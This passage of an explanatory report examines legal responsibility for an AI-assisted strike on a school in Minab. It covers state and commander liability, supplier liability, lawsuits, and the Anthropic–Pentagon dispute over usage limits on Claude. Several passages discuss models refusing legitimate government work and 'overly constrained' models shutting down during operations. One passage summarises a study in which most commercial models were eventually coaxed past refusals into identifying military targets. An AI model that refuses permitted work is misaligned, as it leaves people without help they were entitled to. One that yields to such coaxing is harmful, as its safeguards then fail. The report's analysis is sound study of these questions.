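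An ally that sends the warehouse record with its date and a warning probably isn't responsible for its partner's careless attack. The case against the ally would be stronger if it had kept sending records after its liaison officers watched the partner strike from old ones without checking them. An ally that knows its AI system makes many mistakes should also pass on the error rate so the partner can decide how much to check.

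The act must also be unlawful for the state that carries it out. If a US strike conflicted only with a rule that binds Britain but not the United States, Britain wouldn't be responsible under Article 16 for helping.

Article 16 also covers help with starting an unlawful war, so an ally that supplies intelligence for an invasion could be responsible even if every target is lawful. Iran says it is pursuing claims against Jordan and several Gulf states over their alleged involvement in the attacks on it, according to The Yeshiva World's *LEGAL OFFENSIVE*. In the reported statements, Iran doesn't specify what each country did or knew, which it would have to show in a claim under Article 16.

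### The officers and leaders

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. A commander who honestly believed that the warehouse held ammunition would lack that intent, even if the belief was careless.

Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. In 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime. In 2009, ICC judges ruled that the Rome Statute's general test of intent and knowledge excludes recklessness. A commander who suspected that the warehouse had changed use and approved the strike anyway might therefore be guilty before one court and not the other.

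Lawyers also disagree about Minab. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an association of judges and lawyers, said the strike must be investigated as a potential war crime. Bo writes that failing to take precautions isn't itself a war crime but can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She argues that the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those who chose the target at least consciously accepted the risk. Her claim goes further than the public evidence, because the analyst's note about the site reportedly never reached commanders. Proof that an officer saw an alert about the school's file and dismissed it would make her case much stronger.

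Measured error rates raise a newer problem about intent. Suppose a commander approves attacks on 1,000 sites from a list that tests have shown to be 95 percent accurate. The commander can honestly believe that any one site is military, but also knows that about 50 of them probably aren't. Under the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. It is unsettled whether a commander who knows the list contains about 50 mistakes, but not which sites they are, would meet that standard. Lists made by people contain mistakes too, but armed forces rarely measure how many. Testing the software could therefore give a prosecutor evidence of what a commander knew, which might tempt a force to test less.

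Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the rule applies only if a human subordinate, not a program, committed a crime. A general who ignores reports that officers approve targets in 20 seconds isn't guilty under this rule if those officers made honest mistakes.

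The crime of aggression concerns the decision to go to war. It covers only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, and only manifest violations of the UN Charter. A president or a top general could commit it, but a staff officer who used a language model to draft the invasion plan could not, nor could an engineer who built the model. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the ICC also can't try citizens of non-member states, such as the United States, for aggression.

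### The model supplier and the software integrator

The ICC can try a company's staff but not the company. The usual charge would be aiding and abetting, which has two main tests. Under the ICC's Rome Statute, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone required only that the helper knew the help would assist a crime and that the help had a substantial effect on the crime. Executives who sell a tool for profit, knowing that the buyer will use it for murder, would be guilty under the knowledge test but could argue under the purpose test that they only wanted the money.

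Courts have convicted suppliers under the knowledge test. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German businessmen to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS used to kill prisoners. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it made into mustard gas. Selling a general-purpose language model to an armed force is much weaker evidence that the seller knew of an unlawful use, because the model has so many lawful ones.

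A supplier may also know very little about what its model does on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played at Minab (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). If he didn't know, neither test would be met for the strike itself. A supplier that later learned its model was helping with repeated crimes, and kept providing it, would be in a weaker legal position.

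The integrator usually knows more, because its engineers can see how staff use the platform. In the warehouse case, it matters who was responsible for the missing date. Bo says that platforms like MSS can flag old data and prompt further checks, and that failing to configure them properly would breach the duty to take precautions. The integrator would have a good defence if officers had turned the warning off, but its staff would be harder to defend if its software had hidden the date by default and it had ignored complaints. Either way, if the commander made an honest mistake, the integrator's staff could not be guilty of aiding and abetting, because there would be no crime to assist.

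Civil claims in the United States became harder to win on 23 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The plaintiffs said that the technology company Cisco had developed surveillance tools that let China identify and arrest them because of their religious beliefs. The court held that neither the Alien Tort Statute, which foreigners had used to sue over human rights abuses, nor the Torture Victim Protection Act allows private claims for aiding and abetting, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*. The votes were 6–3 on the first statute and 8–1 on the second (FBT Gibbons, *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*). The Alien Tort Statute now supports only three historically recognised kinds of claim, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under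 the ATS and TVPA*.

Families could try an ordinary negligence claim instead, but American courts have rejected one in a very similar case. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992 because US law bars suits over combat in wartime.

### Lawsuits and inquiries in 2026

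Most of the legal action over Minab comes from Iran, and nearly all the information about it comes from Iranian officials and state media. In November, Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reported that the government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and the four European countries. Vice President Majid Ansari said that some lawsuits had been filed and others were still being registered, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Neither report shows that a court has agreed to hear a case. European courts would probably dismiss suits against the United States, because states are generally immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in war.

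Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026) reported on 30 November that families and survivors had testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran. An Iranian judicial official told reporters that Iran's courts had already issued nearly $300 billion in judgments against the United States, according to The Yeshiva World. Iran can enforce these judgments only against American property within its reach, and the official said it had seized some assets and vessels.

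Ansari also said that a complaint about the June 2025 war had reached the Iran–US Claims Tribunal, and that one about the February attack was nearly ready. The two countries set up this tribunal in 1981 to settle disputes after the Iranian revolution. It can rule on whether they have kept the agreements they made that year, which include an American promise not to intervene militarily in Iran's internal affairs. Iran may therefore be able to bring the case there, though the United States could argue that the promise doesn't cover a war between the two states.

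Sputnik also reports that Iran is considering going to the ICC. Iran isn't a member either, so it would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction, which could expose its own officials to prosecution. The UN mission that accused the United States of war crimes also found grounds to believe that Iran had committed crimes against humanity, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission can't bring criminal cases.

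No lawsuit against Palantir or Anthropic over Minab appears to have been filed.

Senators tried in June to block Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its Minab investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). On 13 July, a group led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October.

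In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate Minab and a second case, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In the second case, US forces reportedly aborted an operation after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that may have contained false, AI-generated information. The senators also asked whether the Pentagon had kept other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting from the public. No inspector general appears to have announced an investigation since.

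### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". If neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what a machine does, it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

The argument is weaker for software that only gives advice, because a person still decides. But the knowledge needed to blame someone may be split among several parties. In the warehouse case, the ally knew how old the record was, the supplier knew that its model sometimes omits dates, and the commander knew that an attack was coming, but nobody knew all three. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI systems make it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it, which makes responsibility harder to assign but doesn't remove it.

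Long before AI, it was hard to assign individual blame when knowledge was scattered across people and agencies. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew weren't to blame for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that, because another agency had given senior leaders wrong information, they shouldn't face criminal charges. The United States still paid China compensation. The existing rules could work similarly for AI. The state would be responsible for the combined failures of its staff, and good records would show whether any individual knew enough to be guilty.

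That reply is persuasive about the law. Records can show who saw a warning, but they can't make carelessness a war crime or give a court jurisdiction. They also help only if investigators outside the chain of command can see them.

Crootof puts the main responsibility on institutions. She compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The US government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Crootof attributes both to confirmation bias, the tendency to read unclear evidence as support for what one already believes. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. An institution can reduce such mistakes by changing how it chooses targets, whether or not it uses AI,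 so blaming the software would not address the main cause.

Crootof accepts that people who didn't act wilfully shouldn't be criminally liable, and that a state isn't responsible if it broke no rule. But this leaves many accident victims with no remedy and gives armed forces too little reason to prevent future accidents. She wants new mechanisms to compensate harmed civilians even when nobody committed a crime.

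Compensation would help families, but it may not change how an armed force behaves. The *Vincennes* settlement paid about $250,000 for each of 248 Iranian victims. At that rate, compensation for the 157 deaths that the UN mission counted in Minab would cost about $39 million, which is very little for a military that spends close to $1 trillion a year. A published finding about what went wrong might embarrass a government more than the payment.

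*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Aviation authorities impose a similar pause when they ground a type of aircraft after a crash. The case for a pause is strongest when the harm may have resulted from a fault in shared software or data, because every headquarters using them could repeat the mistake the next day.

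## Who can obtain this help, and who sets its limits?

Courts and inquiries deal with an attack after it happens, but companies and governments can set limits earlier by deciding who may use a model and for what.

### Usage policies, military models and closed networks

A company can monitor what users ask, train its model to refuse certain requests, and make customers agree to a usage policy that forbids certain uses. These controls are weaker on a military network. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes how they work for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that national security agencies have used since March 2025. Its monitoring software gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model that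 the Pentagon has deployed. It therefore relies on the customer's promise to follow the usage policy, and would have to learn of a breach from someone else.

Government agencies want adapted models because public ones can refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. (A content filter also cut off some of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in MA-Bench.)

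The government decides which models reach its networks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before staff can use it. These checks cover security and performance, while the contract and the law govern what an officer may ask the model to do.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

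In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's site for unclassified AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

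Neither restriction covered most of AI's uses in military planning. An officer could still use Claude to summarise intelligence, rank targets or draft a plan, as long as people decided on the attacks. Central Command reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran while both restrictions were in the contract. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier may set limits at all.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

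Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March. The following morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract wording.

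Michael had set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo, arguing that the armed forces would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which could disable or alter the model during a war. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the raid on Venezuela. In a later statement to the court, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction.

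Anthropic replied that it had no way to access a deployed model and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government has since backed away from the claim about secret access, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque model.

The most troubling part of the Pentagon's account is the phone call that Anthropic apparently offered as a way to loosen a restriction, because a commander facing a drone attack can't wait for a company to answer. But the call would have mattered only for the two restricted uses, not for the staff work that Claude was already doing.

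### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product and so deny its function |
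| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Tillman's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* reports that Lin blocked the measures in March because they appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That may be true, but it applies to every supplier's models. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

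The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without having a bad motive. Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

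Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaces Anthropic must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's concern about dependence is reasonable, since a force can lose a model it relies on even if the supplier means no harm. But any supplier can retire a model or fall behind its rivals, so the concern is a better argument for buying from several companies than for labelling one of them a security risk. Michael has made a similar argument, calling the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake whether or not there was a dispute.

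For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the Washington court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

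The armed forces have meanwhile moved most of their work to other suppliers. On 10 September, Michael said that the move was about 90 percent complete, including all the work on MSS, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have confirmed since then that it finished on time. Michael also said that MSS users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but gave no measurements and speaks for one side in the lawsuit.

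### When the only limit is the law

The Pentagon announced that tools from the suppliers replacing Anthropic were for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Anthropic had resisted that wording. The terms may differ between suppliers, since San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* reports that one company said its contract required human oversight in certain situations.

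A company that accepts any lawful use of its AI gives up its own limits and relies on the law, which in practice means the government's reading of it. Government lawyers decide whether a planned use is lawful, often in secret, so a supplier would have to find out about a use before it could object.

That reading can change while the contract stays the same. For example, the Pentagon reversed its position on presuming civilian status in 2023, so a contract allowing any lawful use could have begun to rule out attacks that it had permitted a year earlier. Such a contract also covers the campaign against Iran, which the government considers lawful but many legal experts don't.

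OpenAI says its signed agreement goes further than the law and bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still allows any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate. A clause that banned only "unlawful surveillance", for example, would sound like a limit but add no restriction beyond existing law. The full text would settle this, but OpenAI had released only snippets by March, according to The Intercept (2026), and the Pentagon released a version with the whole section on system oversight blacked out.

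The Intercept obtained that version through a lawsuit, among more than 400 pages of contract papers described in its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The first contracts, from July 2025, went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and were worth up to $200 million each. They let the Pentagon brief the companies on its missions and threats, and the companies agreed to advise it on its AI strategy. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI can send engineers to work inside combat commands. So companies can influence how armed forces use AI even without a usage policy, though the engineers may be there only to make the software work. The papers from Google and xAI contain no section on oversight, but the two companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government has yet to release, may have one.

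One document described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft and that the final contract has no such wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The denials may well be right, but the matching section of the later contract for classified networks is blacked out, so outsiders can't check what replaced the phrase. A low refusal rate can serve a legitimate purpose, since a planner needs a model that will discuss an air defence site, but it also means that the model will stop fewer bad requests and people will have to catch more of them.

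People who disagree about much else object to letting companies set the limits. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, says decisions about war must rest with officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold technology is a risk even without intent to sabotage. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, also worries about private companies making wartime judgments that are the state's duty. Companies can also drop their limits quickly. OpenAI's terms banned military use until 2024, and Google dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

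Congress could write limits into law that would apply to every supplier and that neither a company nor the Pentagon could negotiate away. The legal fight over Claude doesn't settle whether Congress should.

### Three million possible users

GenAI.mil gives many more people access than the classified systems do. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three may handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, which covers much of what a planning staff writes.

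More than 1.3 million people had adopted the site by May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). That is about 43 percent of those with access, but the total may include people who tried the site only once.

Officials with access gave DefenseScoop different accounts of the benefit. One refuses to look at any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, reported getting as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. That official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, although the Pentagon says other staff have built agents there. If the comparison is typical, a staff's uplift depends heavily on which tools and data it can use on its network, and buying a better model won't remove those limits.

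### Who else gains?

People outside the Pentagon can get some of the same help from public chatbots. In November 2026, researchers at Vals AI, which tests AI models, reported that about half of the commercial models they examined identified military targets when first asked, and that almost all did so eventually (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). Refusals in public models are therefore a weak barrier against a determined user, and may do more to hinder an honest planner who gives up after the first one.

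The finding shows which questions the models will answer. It doesn't establish uplift, because a base that a model names may already appear on public maps or may have closed years ago.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can run them without the developer's knowledge. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers. The MA-Bench scores suggest that a force that no American company will supply can still get most of a leading model's planning ability from an open-weight model.

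A small army with a downloaded model could draft orders faster, summarise captured documents or check a supply plan. It wouldn't get the rest of MSS or the American satellites and drones that supply its data, so it would still need a sensor to detect a mobile launcher. It would be at less of a disadvantage in finding fixed sites, because companies sell satellite images.

Smaller forces may therefore gain most from help with staff work they lack the people to do. A headquarters with three planning officers could benefit more from a competent first draft than one with thirty, but it would also have fewer people to notice what the draft left out.

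### Do international initiatives reach decision support?

The UN General Assembly has adopted two non-binding resolutions on military AI. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the first, in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, and asks governments for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons. These include decision support systems, which the ICRC discussed in its submission. The second resolution, in 2025, arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026.

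The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover advisory software. The document that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 lists decision-support systems in combat among the uses that need particular attention. It isn't binding either, and support for the process among the major powers has declined. The United States and China both backed the statement from the first summit, in 2023, but China didn't back the Seoul document. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

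The process most likely to produce binding rules mostly leaves out decision support. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but that the governments left open whether it will be binding. Software that only proposes targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, so it falls outside these talks.

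The talks could still affect such software indirectly. To define when a weapon is too autonomous, the experts may have to say how much time and information a person needs to make a real decision. If they do, critics could apply the same standard to a headquarters that approves targets in 20 seconds, even though the rules themselves wouldn't cover it.
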